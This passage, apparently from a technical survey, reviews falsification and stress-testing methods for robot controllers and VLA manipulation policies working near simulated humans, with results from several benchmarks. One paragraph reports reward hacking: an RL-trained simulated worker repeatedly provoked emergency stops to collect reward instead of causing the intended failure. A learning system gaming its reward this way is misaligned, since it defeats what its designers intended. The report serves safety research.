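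The newest option is to ask a language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave one the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the last ten attempts with their scores, then asked for the next input. Using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the method matched or beat the best 2025 competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six, the first simulation found a violation in every run. Much of this success comes from what the model has already learned about inputs such as a throttle. A smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average to violate the speed limit when the inputs were unnamed, but 1.4 when the prompt included the names and the requirement. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. The method found no violation of four requirements in any of its ten runs, though each run had only 100 simulations.

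### The worst failure, the likeliest failure and many failures

A search that stops at the first negative score returns whichever violation it reaches first. That can be enough, for instance when testing whether the cell has any fault at all. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task, which needs a different objective.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* addresses this task with a reinforcement learner that acts as the adversary. At each time step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a sideways movement of the hand. Over many runs it learns which choices lead to failure. In the usual form of the method, it receives a large penalty when a run ends without a failure, and the penalty is often larger the further the system stayed from failing. At every step its reward also includes the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance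 it chose. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

Suppose one collision requires three disturbances with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and another requires three with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1. The first collision has a probability of 0.004 and a reward of −5.5. The second has a probability of 0.0005 and a reward of −7.6, so the learner is trained to choose the first. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used this approach to look for failures and their likelihoods in a commercial system still under development.

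The tester has to supply those probabilities. Engineers have measurements of wind and radar noise, but usually very little data on how a worker's hand moves in a bin of brackets. If the tester guesses the distribution, the search can still find real violations, but its ranking of them by likelihood is also a guess.

To find the worst failure, the search continues past zero and minimises the score as far as the budget allows. In the bin, it might find the scenario in which the gripper presses hardest on trapped fingers. That scenario helps in deciding how strong a protective measure must be, though the worker often behaves very oddly in such extreme cases.

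A developer who wants to repair a controller needs many different failures, but a search that only restarts tends to rediscover the easiest one. Shi and colleagues split a combined requirement into its parts and choose which part to try to violate next. For the bin, the parts would be separation, impact on a free hand and pressure on a trapped one. Nine times out of ten their program picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the part whose lowest score so far is closest to a violation or furthest past zero. Across eight control systems, the violations it found covered 83.9 per cent of the parts, against 35.3 per cent for the standard tool. Without this selection method, coverage fell to 46.0 per cent. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* also seeks varied failures, but uses them to study how severity is distributed. It adapts stress testing to collect many likely failures of three driving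 policies.

### Large networks and camera images

The policy must make a new decision at each step of a rollout, which requires a lot of computation if the network is large. If one rollout of a VLA model took a minute, a competition-sized search of 1,500 rollouts would take 25 hours on one machine. Even the small network that steers a simulated car in Shi and colleagues' experiments used 79 per cent of the search time.

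To address this, they search with a stand-in for the network that takes little compute. Their program first fits one or a few linear formulas to the network's behaviour. For the car, the steering command becomes 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272, where η is the heading angle and d is the distance from the centre of the road. The program then uses simulated annealing to look for violations that occur when the formulas control the system. It replays each one with the real network, and if the network stays safe, the program uses the false alarm to adjust the formula.

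In batches of 50 searches per system, repeated ten times, every search with the proxy found a violation, compared with 54.5 per cent of searches with the standard tool. On the five systems where both found violations, the proxy cut the average time to find one from 33.2 to 2.6 seconds. These success rates are for controllers already known to fail, because Shi and colleagues left out seven systems whose controllers had never broken a rule in earlier experiments. The replay removes false alarms, but no step recovers failures that the network has and the formula lacks, even though testers hope to catch such odd behaviour by the network.

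The controllers in that study take between 2 and 18 numbers as input. A camera image has many thousands, and Shi and colleagues describe images as the main limitation of their method. Searching directly over images would not help much, because most combinations of pixels do not correspond to any possible scene. Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over descriptions of the surroundings and use the simulator to render the camera images.

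Their test case is a simulated car on a winding track, steered by a neural network that receives a 100 × 50 pixel image. The search places three round obstacles so that the car hits something. Their own method, meta-planning, grows a tree of environments. Each branch moves one or more obstacles and re-simulates the drive only from the moment at which the car's sensor would have noticed the change. The averages over 20 searches per method were:

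| Search method | Environments tried | Calls to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Evolutionary search | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning without guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Meta-planning with full guidance | 89 | 4,524 |

Evolutionary search tried slightly more environments than random sampling, even though a score guided it. The comparison covers one track and one network, and the Bayesian optimiser ran with default settings, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other problems. Part of the saving also depends on the camera's position. An obstacle appears in a car's camera images only when the car gets near it, whereas the camera above the bin shows the whole heap from the first frame. Moving one bracket would change every image, and the program would have to simulate the whole rollout again. Changing when the hand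 arrives would require less new simulation, because everything before its arrival stays the same.

### Scores that give no direction

Guided search needs scores that differ between scenarios. Under four of the competition's requirements, one for each gear, the car must stay in a newly selected gear for at least 2.5 seconds. Because gears are whole numbers, the robustness score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 whatever the driver does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute two of their method's complete failures to this.

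The contact property has the same problem. The force margin 1 − F/F_max equals 1 in every rollout without contact, whether the gripper missed the hand by a millimetre or a metre. A policy that freezes whenever it sees a hand creates another flat region, since the separation margin counts only while the arm moves. One remedy is to guide the search with a second quantity, such as the distance between the fingers and the nearest place where the gripper could trap them, and still use the force limit to decide whether a rollout violates the property.

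ATheNA, one of the competition tools, works this way. Its developers studied the car model and wrote a score that steers the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent. With this score, ATheNA found a violation of the first-gear requirement in five of ten runs, compared with one for random sampling. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learner and rewards it at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. It succeeded in all ten runs, after 40.7 simulations on average, but on a more restricted class of inputs.

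Another approach changes the robustness formula. The standard formula scores an "always" requirement by only the worst moment of a rollout. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tried an additive version that also counts the other moments, and found that the better choice depended on both the system and the requirement.

### No method wins everywhere

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train neural-network controllers for nine industrial control systems, then tested both these and the original controllers with four search methods. The methods were simulated annealing; CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts and reshapes a cloud of samples; Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of points downhill; and SOAR, which restarts its search adaptively. Each method had 30 runs per controller, with up to 300 simulations per run. The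 table shows, for some of the controllers, how many runs found a safety violation.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Engine fuel, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
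| Steam condenser, learned (each of three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some methods broke the conventional engine controller and others broke this learned one, but none broke both. Every method missed at least one controller that another method could break. A tester who used only annealing on the learned engine controller would have found no violation in 30 searches, although Nelder–Mead broke that controller every time. It therefore makes sense to divide a testing budget among several methods. The experiment cannot show whether the learned condenser controllers are safer than the conventional one, which failed at the first attempt, or whether all four methods missed their faults.

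### Policies that act at random

All these methods assume that each scenario has one score. If a policy samples its actions at random, the same scenario can fail in one rollout and pass in the next, so it has a failure probability p instead of a single score.

A tester who fixes the policy's random numbers to make a counterexample repeatable can also let the search choose them. AdaStress, a NASA stress-testing tool documented on JuliaHub, can draw values for a simulator's random variables and pass them back for the next step. Using this method on the policy's random numbers would quickly find the unluckiest series of actions, but that series might occur only once in a million shifts.

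The alternative is to run each scenario n times and count the failures, k. The estimate of p is k/n, and it is rough when n is small. Three failures in 20 runs give 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 36 per cent. Thirty in 200 narrow the interval to between 11 and 21 per cent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so 20 runs will expose a scenario with p = 0.15 about 96 per cent of the time, but one with p = 0.01 only 18 per cent of the time.

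The search also needs a new objective. Averaging the margins can hide a violation. For example, nine rollouts at +0.30 m and one at −0.14 m average +0.26 m. The share of failed runs avoids this but is zero for most scenarios, so the search again can't tell which of them are closer to failing. A low percentile of the margins, such as the tenth, is a reasonable compromise because it falls as the bad runs get worse and still distinguishes between scenarios that have not failed yet.

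Twenty runs of each of 1,500 one-minute scenarios would take three weeks on one machine, so it is better to run most scenarios once or twice and repeat only those with low scores. This selection creates a bias, however, because low scores are partly due to chance. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each, and every scenario has a true failure probability of 5 per cent. By chance alone, about one of them will fail four times or more and appear to have a failure rate of at least 40 per cent. The tester should therefore rerun the selected scenarios with fresh random numbers and report only the new counts.

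Even then, the result is the failure probability of only one scenario. The cell's overall failure rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs, and estimating it when failures are rare requires further methods. For example, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) combines importance sampling with adaptive stress testing.

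## How is hazardous human behaviour simulated?

A search can find only the accidents that its simulated worker can cause. If the worker always follows the instructions, the tests miss hazards that appear when somebody skips a step, walks round a barrier or reaches back for a dropped part. If the worker can do anything, the search finds collisions that no real worker would cause. In his thesis, Huck notes that unrealistic violations waste computing time and distract from serious ones. Impossible actions, such as putting down a part that the worker never picked up, can also halt the simulation.

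Huck, Ledermann and Kröger tried several ways to resolve this dilemma. In each of their experiments, a program searched for dangerous behaviour by a simulated worker near a robot that was pre-programmed rather than controlled by a learned policy. The researchers planted the flaws that the search had to find, so the results measure how well a method finds known hazards, not how common hazards are in real cells.

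### Work steps and movements

In their 2021 study, Huck and colleagues simulated a worker who carries parts to a robot arm by combining a sequence of work steps with values for walking speed and the part's position. The normal sequence is to walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for a driverless vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait again. Forgetting to wait changes the sequence, hurrying changes the walking speed, and some accidents happen only when both kinds of change are present.

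A state machine tracks where the worker and the part are, and rejects any of the 4,096 possible sequences that contains an impossible step. A worker could physically carry out all 266 remaining sequences, though most contain mistakes.

The search then ranks these sequences by their distance from the normal one. The distance is the smallest number of basic errors (inserting, omitting or replacing a step, or swapping two neighbouring steps) that would turn the normal sequence into the other. A worker who waits before putting the part down, instead of afterwards, has swapped two steps, so that sequence has a distance of 1. The search simulates the closest sequences first, because a real worker is more likely to make one or two mistakes than five.

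### The risk metric

To decide which sequences deserve more attention, the search gives every moment of a simulation a risk score r, which has three cases:

- r = 0 if the robot is slower than a threshold, typically 0.25 m/s;
- r = e^(−d) if the robot is faster and is d metres away from the worker;
- r = 1 + F/F_max if the robot is faster and touches the worker with force F, where F_max is the limit for that part of the body.

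A run's score is its highest r. This score rises with danger, whereas a robustness score falls. A fast robot scores 0.37 at one metre and 0.90 at ten centimetres, and any contact with it scores more than 1. The score can therefore guide the search before any contact occurs.

Huck and colleagues counted a run as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, which corresponds to 70 per cent of the force limit. In the bin-picking cell, the 206 N knock on a free hand would score 1.74 and count as hazardous, although it is within the 280 N limit.

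The speed threshold is a weak point for a cell like this one, because an arm that pins a hand against the wall of the bin at 0.2 m/s would score 0. For a hand that cannot recoil, the collision model behind ISO/TS 15066 gives a force of 173 N at that speed, above the 140 N limit for trapped hands. Anyone who uses the metric for work in tight spaces should lower the threshold or drop it.

### When guidance helps

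The 2021 search first simulates the sequences with normal speeds and positions, starting with those closest to the normal workflow. It then adjusts the speeds and positions in the highest-scoring sequences with the Nelder–Mead method, using up to eight simulations for each sequence.

With a budget of 500 simulations, this search found an average of 34 hazardous behaviours over ten test runs, while random search found 26.7. With 300 simulations, it found 16.9 and random search found 17.2. It probably lost its advantage largely because of how it divides its budget. It reserves up to 60 per cent for the first stage, which tries different sequences. With 500 simulations, it could try all 266 sequences and had 234 simulations left for adjusting speeds and positions. With 300, it tried only the 180 sequences closest to normal and had 120 simulations left, enough to adjust about fifteen sequences.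 The hazards it found with the smaller budget were closer to normal work than those from random search, with an average of 2.6 errors against 3.0, so they may be more useful.

Random search also drew from the 266 possible sequences, so the comparison does not measure any contribution from the state machine. A third version, which picked sequences at random in proportion to their risk, did worse than both, with 23.7 and 11.9 hazards, because it used too many simulations on sequences with little risk.

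Huck later found a clearer pattern in a simulated gearbox assembly, modelled on a workstation in a German car plant. Here a tree search chose the work steps. Random search found more hazardous sequences than this guided search when the cell had no safeguards, but fewer once Huck added a light curtain. The faster the curtain stopped the robot, the larger the advantage of guidance became. His explanation is that a badly protected cell has so many dangerous sequences that broad random sampling finds plenty of them. Guidance is worth using in cells that are already fairly safe, where a tester would most want help.

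### Adversarial workers in six workplaces

The earlier studies built behaviour from smaller pieces. In 2020, Huck and colleagues combined five walking and turning movements with six upper-body positions, such as bending forward or to the left. Each of the 30 combinations lasted 0.2 seconds and a sequence contained eight, so the search covered only the last 1.6 seconds before a possible accident. The tester chose where the worker stood at the start.

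*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* added standing still to the worker's possible actions, which brought the number of combinations to 36 and the number of possible sequences to about 2.8 trillion. It also gave the worker a jointed arm. Including arm movements among the actions would have made the search space even larger, so the program instead checks, whenever the robot is near, whether any arm position could touch it without passing through a fence. This lets the worker reach round barriers. However, the arm takes no time to extend, so the program can report contacts that a real worker would be too slow to make.

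People who had not helped to develop the method designed six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. Tree search and random search each had ten test runs per workplace, with up to 320 sequences per run. The table gives the average number of sequences before the search found the hazard, with the number of unsuccessful runs in brackets.

| Workplace | Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
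|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a feed opening | The robot passes too close to the opening | 16.3 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
| Sensor mat | The mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| Scanner that slows the robot | The reduced speed is still too high for contact with the head | 83.1 (0) | 115.8 (1) |
| Light curtain | The robot sticks out too far to stop in time | 14.9 (0) | 28.5 (0) |
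| Two robots with separate scanners | A worker can enter one zone and reach the other robot | 69.4 (0) | 174.3 (2) |
| Heavy workpiece | The speed limit ignores the weight of the load | 24.6 (0) | 71.1 (0) |

Tree search missed one hazard in 60 runs and random search missed seven. In the failed tree search run, the simulated worker went round the right side of the sensor mat and touched a slow part of the robot near its base. This contact scored fairly high without exceeding the force limit. The search kept returning to it and never found the serious collision on the left.

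Some of the reported hazards may be artefacts of the scoring. The program estimates force from the robot's speed but not its direction, so it can count a touch as a hazard even when the robot's arm is moving away. The paper therefore has a person replay each violation and decide whether it could happen in the real workplace.

### A walker that collected near misses

A tester can also train the simulated worker by reinforcement learning. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, did this with a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The simulation ran the code of a real controller that predicts where people will walk and calculates a path around them. This controller is not a learned policy. Laser scanners stop the robot if somebody gets too close. At every step the simulated worker chose a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate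 of up to 90 degrees per second.

At first the worker's reward was the sum of the risk scores at every moment. The worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step aside so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. This long series of near misses earned more than a collision, which would have ended the run. This is reward hacking, where the learner maximises its reward without doing what the designer intended. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the highest risk score in each run, much as the robustness of an "always" property depends only on the worst moment.

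With the corrected reward, the trained worker caused more collisions than a random worker in 24 of 27 comparisons, but the collisions were hardly more varied. Huck and colleagues sorted them into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. Across nine test set-ups, the trained worker found more types than the random worker in four set-ups, fewer in one and the same number in the other four. A long list of collisions may therefore contain only a few different problems.

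### Other ways to generate motion

The simulated workers in these studies can perform only a short list of predefined movements. The list includes leaning into a bin, but the workers cannot lose their balance or react to the robot. The 2020 model also used the height and arm length of a single test person, so its results may not hold for somebody with a longer reach. Four other approaches differ mainly in which behaviours they can simulate beyond ordinary work.

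| Source of motion | Leaning in | Startle | Stumbling | Reacting to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of movements with adjustable numbers | Yes | Only if the tester adds it | Only if the tester adds it | Only through the choices of the search |
| Replayed motion capture | If recorded | If recorded, at a fixed moment | If recorded | No |
| Generative motion model | Yes | Rarely, if the training recordings lack it | Rarely, if the training recordings lack it | Only if the robot's motion is an input |
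| Physics-based human policy | Yes | Only if training included it | Possible, but perhaps not as people do it | Yes, within what it learned |
| Worst-case reachable set | Covered | Covered, if the assumed speed is high enough | Covered, if the assumed speed is high enough | Covers all reactions without choosing one |

Motion capture records real people, so every movement is one that somebody has made. The recording does not react to the robot, so if the robot's arm swings towards the worker's hand, the hand keeps moving towards its bracket. A search can shift the recording in time, speed it up or start it from another place, but each change makes it less certain that a person could move that way.

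Generative motion models learn from large collections of recordings and produce new movements of the same kind. They offer more variety than a fixed set of clips, and a search can vary their inputs. They are less suited to safety testing because the recordings rarely show people stumbling or recoiling from a robot, which leaves the models few examples of these movements to learn from. Models that only produce poses also do not account for weight or balance.

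A physics-based human policy controls a simulated body with mass, joints and limited strength, which can push against the robot and be pushed by it. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy to play a patient whom a robot helps out of a chair, though they did so to train the robot, not to search for violations. The simulated patient was rewarded for taking part in the task, for moving in a way that a second network could not distinguish from motion capture, and for varying its behaviour between runs. The motion capture for each task consisted of twelve demonstrations by six people.

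Their comparison of training methods measures the trade-off between realism and variety. Realism here is the average score from a network that compares the motion with the recordings, and variety is the typical spread of joint angles across runs.

| Rewards in addition to the task | Realism | Variety (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and variety | 0.384 | 0.091 |
| Realism only | 0.356 | 0.030 |
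| Variety only | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| Neither | 0.003 | 0.048 |

The patient's motion was most varied when it looked nothing like a person's. With both rewards, it was three times as varied by this measure as with the realism reward alone, and looked no less human. An adversarial search can also make motion less realistic, because it pushes the worker towards extremes.

This simulated patient's behaviour depends on the robot's. When Ban and colleagues reran 60 successful cases and made the robot stop lifting partway, the patient failed to stand up in all of them. A replayed recording would have stood up regardless. But the patient's policy learned to cooperate with a robot that followed a script, and they state that it is not meant to model how people recover from arbitrary robot behaviour. They discard such cases when collecting training data and count them as failures when testing the robot.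 A falsification test would need a simulated person who responds believably when the robot misbehaves, and this training does not cover that situation.

A reachable set contains every point that a person could reach within a given time, so it doesn't require predicting how they will move. If a hand can move at no more than 1.6 m/s, after 0.4 seconds it is within 0.64 m of where it started. The protective separation distance already uses this reasoning for a person who walks straight towards the robot. The set covers flinching, falling and grabbing, provided that the assumed top speed is high enough. Assuming 3 m/s would increase the radius after 0.4 seconds to 1.2 m.

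A reachable set doesn't specify a particular movement, so it can show that contact was possible, but not how hard the contact would be or whether the hand could get away. It would be nearly useless for testing contact force in the bin, because a radius of 0.64 m takes in most of an ordinary bin, and almost every rollout in which the arm moves near a hand would count as a possible collision. The arm check in *Virtual Adversarial Humans* is a compromise, since it considers every arm position but uses the search to choose how the person walks.

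No single method is sufficient. A sensible test of the bin cell might use recorded reaches to simulate ordinary work, manually scripted movements to simulate sudden withdrawals and slips, and reachable sets to check whether the separation distance is large enough.

### Keeping the adversary plausible

The simplest safeguard against absurd behaviour is to limit each simulated movement to what a human body can do. The next simplest is to limit the mistakes the simulated person can make. *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) sorts operator errors into three groups. Errors of time include repeating a step, leaving one out or starting too early. Errors of space put the person or a tool in the wrong place. In errors of goal, the operator performs the right step at the right time and place, but does it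 badly. In one of the paper's examples, an operator keeps adjusting a fixture that is already in position, and their hand is still there when the robot arrives.

Askarpour and colleagues face the same problem, although they formally verify a logical model rather than search in a simulator. They cap the number of errors to limit false alarms and keep the model manageable. A cap is stricter than a ranking because it excludes behaviour that a ranking would only leave until later. In the 2021 search with 500 simulations, the hazardous behaviours were on average 3.2 errors away from normal work, so a cap of two would have excluded many of them.

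A tester could also penalise the search for unlikely behaviour, as adaptive stress testing does, or for unrealistic motion, with a network like the one used to judge the simulated patient. Both methods require recordings of people at work, and both are biased against behaviour missing from those recordings. A model trained on people who did not stumble would assign a stumble a low probability, and penalising it would steer the search away from some of the most dangerous things that people really do.

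Another option is to exclude collisions that are the person's fault. In the mobile-robot study, Huck and colleagues did not count cases in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. Excluding collisions with a stationary robot is consistent with speed and separation monitoring, which applies only to moving parts. But the required distance is the same whether the person or the robot closes the gap, so excluding collisions from behind would hide a violation of the separation property, even though it may be a fair way to judge the controller.

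### Who decides what is foreseeable

Safety standards require designers to account for people who do not follow the instructions. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for behaviour that the designer did not intend but could readily have predicted. Askarpour and colleagues attribute most unintended operator behaviour to such misuse, but the term does not specify which movements to simulate.

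Whoever builds the test decides in advance which kinds of misuse the search can cover, by choosing the list of actions, the rules of the state machine and the range of speeds. For example, one of the workstations in Huck's thesis has a button that keeps the robot running while somebody stands inside the scanner's field. A tester who assumed that nobody would misuse the button, and left it off the list, could never find the collisions it makes possible. Showing the list to people who do the job would help, since they know which shortcuts are common.

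Even a careful list of worker behaviours will be incomplete. In Huck's gearbox cell, the simulated worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. Huck's two-level analysis missed this hazard because its event model did not include such an event. The direct search found it because the simulator modelled the elbow and the button as solid objects in the right places. Detailed geometry can thus reveal some misuse that nobody thought of, as long as the simulated worker is free to move in ways that cause it.

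### Can an implausible failure still matter?

In 2020, Huck and colleagues ignored how probable an action was. The case for doing so is that a strange movement can expose an ordinary design flaw. In the mobile-robot study, the simulated worker waited for the robot to come alongside and then stepped into a gap between its front and rear scanner fields. Hardly anyone would do that on purpose, but a worker who steps back from a shelf without looking could end up in the same gap, and closing it protects people in both cases.

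A violation found with an unrealistic human movement still matters if it reveals a fault that exists whatever the person does, such as a gap between two scanner fields or a mat that is too narrow, but not if it depends on the strange movement itself. A tester can tell which is the case by starting from the counterexample and searching for the smallest departure from normal work that still causes a violation. If one forgotten step or a slightly faster walk is enough, it hardly matters that the original movement was odd. If the collision no longer happens when the worker moves realistically, there may be nothing to repair.

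With a learned policy, this check is more important but harder to interpret, because there is no physical gap to measure. A VLA model that hits a hand on a bizarre path might fail to respond to hands in general, or the camera image might be unlike anything in its training data. Rerunning the scenario with small changes to the hand's path, speed and appearance would help separate these explanations. If the arm also hits hands that make ordinary reaches, the bizarre path was only where the search first found a more general fault.

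## How do learned manipulation policies behave around simulated people?

Researchers have used benchmarks rather than falsification to test learned manipulation policies around simulated people. Three benchmarks from 2026 put a person or a hand beside the robot, and a fourth tests whether vision-language models can recognise a collision between a robot and a person.

Outside these benchmarks, there is little evidence. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) ran VLA models on a conventional arm and a soft robot while a person moved freely around the scene. The person's movement did not affect the models' performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace. The paper presents this as robustness, but a policy that ignored people would pass the same check.

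Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, gave three VLA models single frames from videos in which a household robot causes harm, for instance by stabbing someone, and checked whether each model's first action would move the gripper towards the harm. The movement was mostly towards the harm for all three models on one collection of videos, and for two of the three on another. Vo and Phung did not compare these results with results for harmless frames, so the models may simply have been reaching for whatever object the task seemed to involve.

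### Four kinds of human activity

Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, put an animated person, or avatar, at a table where a robot arm is working. Their 37 tasks fall into four groups, according to how the person changes the robot's job:

- **Cueing (7 tasks):** the person's activity shows what the robot should do. For example, the avatar drinks from a cup and the robot should pour more water.
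- **Contribution (10 tasks):** the avatar does part of the job, such as stacking one of three bowls.
- **Interruption (10 tasks):** the avatar picks up an object that the robot is about to grasp, and the robot has to wait for it.
- **Co-presence (10 tasks):** the avatar does unrelated work nearby.

Interruption is the closest match to the bin-picking cell, where a worker may reach for the same bracket as the gripper. The avatars replay clips of recorded human motion, with the arm adjusted to reach the right object. A contribution starts at a random early moment, while an interruption starts when the gripper gets near the relevant object. Once a clip has started, the avatar does not adapt to the robot's actions.

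At every time step, a program computes the distance between the arm and the avatar's body. Any contact makes the episode a failure, even if the robot finishes the task. Zhou and colleagues trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task and ran each policy for 100 new episodes per task. They also ran two conventional planners. Both receive the exact positions of all objects, but only one receives the avatar's pose and current activity.

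| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Time within 10 cm of the avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner informed about the avatar | 99% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Planner not informed about the avatar | 48% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| π0 (VLA model) | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| ACT (imitation learning) | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy (imitation learning) | 9% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA (small VLA model) | 6% | 21.4% | 9.3% |

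The most successful learned policy, π0, hit the avatar twice as often as ACT. ACT also had the largest average minimum distance from the avatar, 13.3 cm compared with 9.5 cm for π0. ACT may have been better at avoiding the avatar, or it may have made less progress towards the objects that the avatar was also using.

The 10 cm figures are harder to interpret. The informed planner never hit anyone but spent 5.7 per cent of its time within 10 cm. Some tasks require the robot to come that close, such as taking a kitchen knife from the avatar's hand. The measure also counts a stationary arm, which speed and separation monitoring would allow. Zhou and colleagues call the threshold their own convention and say it does not establish compliance with any standard.

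An avatar's presence alone can make a task much harder. When Zhou and colleagues trained the ACT policy separately on each task, using demonstrations without people, it succeeded in 42 per cent of episodes with nobody there and 14 per cent with an avatar doing unrelated work nearby. Success was 10 per cent when the avatar did part of the task and 5 per cent when it interrupted. Training with avatars raised success near an avatar doing unrelated work only to 19 per cent.

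In some tasks, what the avatar does also makes a large difference. π0 succeeded in 93 per cent of episodes when it stacked bowls beside an avatar doing unrelated work. Success fell to 32 per cent when the avatar picked up one of the bowls to inspect it, and to 2 per cent when the avatar stacked a bowl itself. Zhou and colleagues attribute 60 to 66 per cent of the learned policies' failures to poor manipulation or poor recovery after the person changed something, and 22 to 27 per cent to collisions. The collision range fits π0 but not ACT, for which collisions can explain at most 11 per cent of failures.

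The co-presence episodes are a weak test of avoidance because the randomly chosen motions rarely cross the robot's path. The planner that had no information about the avatar succeeded in 97 per cent of these episodes, so it hit the avatar in at most 3 per cent. It must have collided in about 40 per cent of episodes in the other three groups to reach its overall collision rate of 29.9 per cent.

### The trial on a real arm

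Zhou and colleagues also trained ACT on simulated demonstrations and ran it on a real xArm that had to put objects into a bin. With no person involved, it succeeded in 40 per cent of 30 trials. When a person threw in one of the objects, a policy trained without people succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13 per cent) and one trained with simulated people succeeded in 10 (33 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. When a person picked up the object the robot was about to grasp, both policies failed every time.

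The trial measured task success but not the distance between the arm and the person. Its results are evidence about whether simulated demonstrations are useful for training, but not about whether the collision rates in the table would hold on a real robot.

### Hands in the robot's path

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight VLA models on four suites of physical tasks, two of which involve people. In the human-robot interaction suite, the robot works with a simulated human stand-in. In the hand-avoidance suite, it must move around a hand that is holding an object in mid-air. The hands are generated by software that models human grasps, and there are 462 combinations of hand and object. A fifth suite, run on two other models, tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

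Each suite has three levels with five tasks per level. In the interaction suite, level 0 is the normal case, level 1 shifts the position of the stand-in and level 2 rewords the instruction. In the avoidance suite, the hand is stationary at level 0 and moves steadily along a line or circle at level 1. At level 2, it has a pose and an object absent from this benchmark's training data. A run counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety constraint, such as a ban on contact or a limit on gripper force. The table gives success rates in per cent.

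| Model | Interaction, levels 0 / 1 / 2 | Hand avoidance, levels 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4 / 22 / 1 | 0 / 21 / 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68 / 80 / 69 | 61 / 51 / 43 |
| π0 | 26 / 30 / 21 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| π0.5 | 85 / 89 / 83 | 55 / 59 / 51 |
| UniVLA | 47 / 44 / 22 | 18 / 30 / 19 |
| VLA-JEPA | 81 / 83 / 59 | 45 / 53 / 47 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69 / 81 / 68 | 51 / 52 / 49 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75 / 85 / 73 | 51 / 55 / 50 |

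Seven of the eight models did better with a moving hand than with a still one. The comparison is not exact because the tasks differ between levels, but a hand that follows a fixed circle is out of the robot's way part of the time. Movement makes a test harder only if it puts the hand where the robot is about to move, and the benchmark does not plan the hand's motion to do that.

The policies often failed without a collision. At level 2 of hand avoidance, π0.5 collided in 10 per cent of runs and failed without colliding in another 39 per cent. Cui and colleagues report that, across the benchmark, arms stopped, oscillated until time ran out or reached for the wrong object. A conventional planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87 per cent of runs and never collided.

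These results also depend on fine-tuning. Every model was first fine-tuned on the benchmark's own collision-free demonstrations, which covered levels 0 and 1. In a separate comparison, π0.5 collided in 76 per cent of runs without any such fine-tuning, and in 60 per cent after fine-tuning on demonstrations that contained no obstacles. A developer who fine-tunes a VLA model on ordinary demonstrations can expect a collision rate closer to 60 per cent than to 10 per cent.

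### Instructors, collaborators and intruders

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated person one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, an intruder disrupts the task, and a collaborator works with the robot, for example by handing over an object. A generative motion model produces the person's movements from text descriptions. Of 2,000 generated interactions, 786 passed automatic and manual checks for problems such as bodies overlapping with objects.

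The benchmark measures task success, timing, response delay, safety and whether steps happen in the right order. The published safety score combines up to four components: avoiding collisions, making safe contact with the person, recognizing contradictory instructions and handling disruptions successfully. A low score therefore doesn't show how often the robot hit somebody.

| Role | GR00T N1.5: success / safety score | π0.5: success / safety score | ACT: success / safety score |
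|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53% / 0.993 | 53% / 0.990 | 43% / 0.984 |
| Collaborator | 50% / 1.000 | 46% / 0.994 | 37% / 0.987 |
| Intruder | 10% / 0.735 | 10% / 0.729 | 10% / 0.721 |

Each task had ten test episodes, so the success rates imply that each policy completed three of its 30 intruder episodes. The policies often continued with their original plan after the person intervened. All three policies still scored perfectly for doing things in the right order, so that measure has little to do with safety when a person gets in the way.

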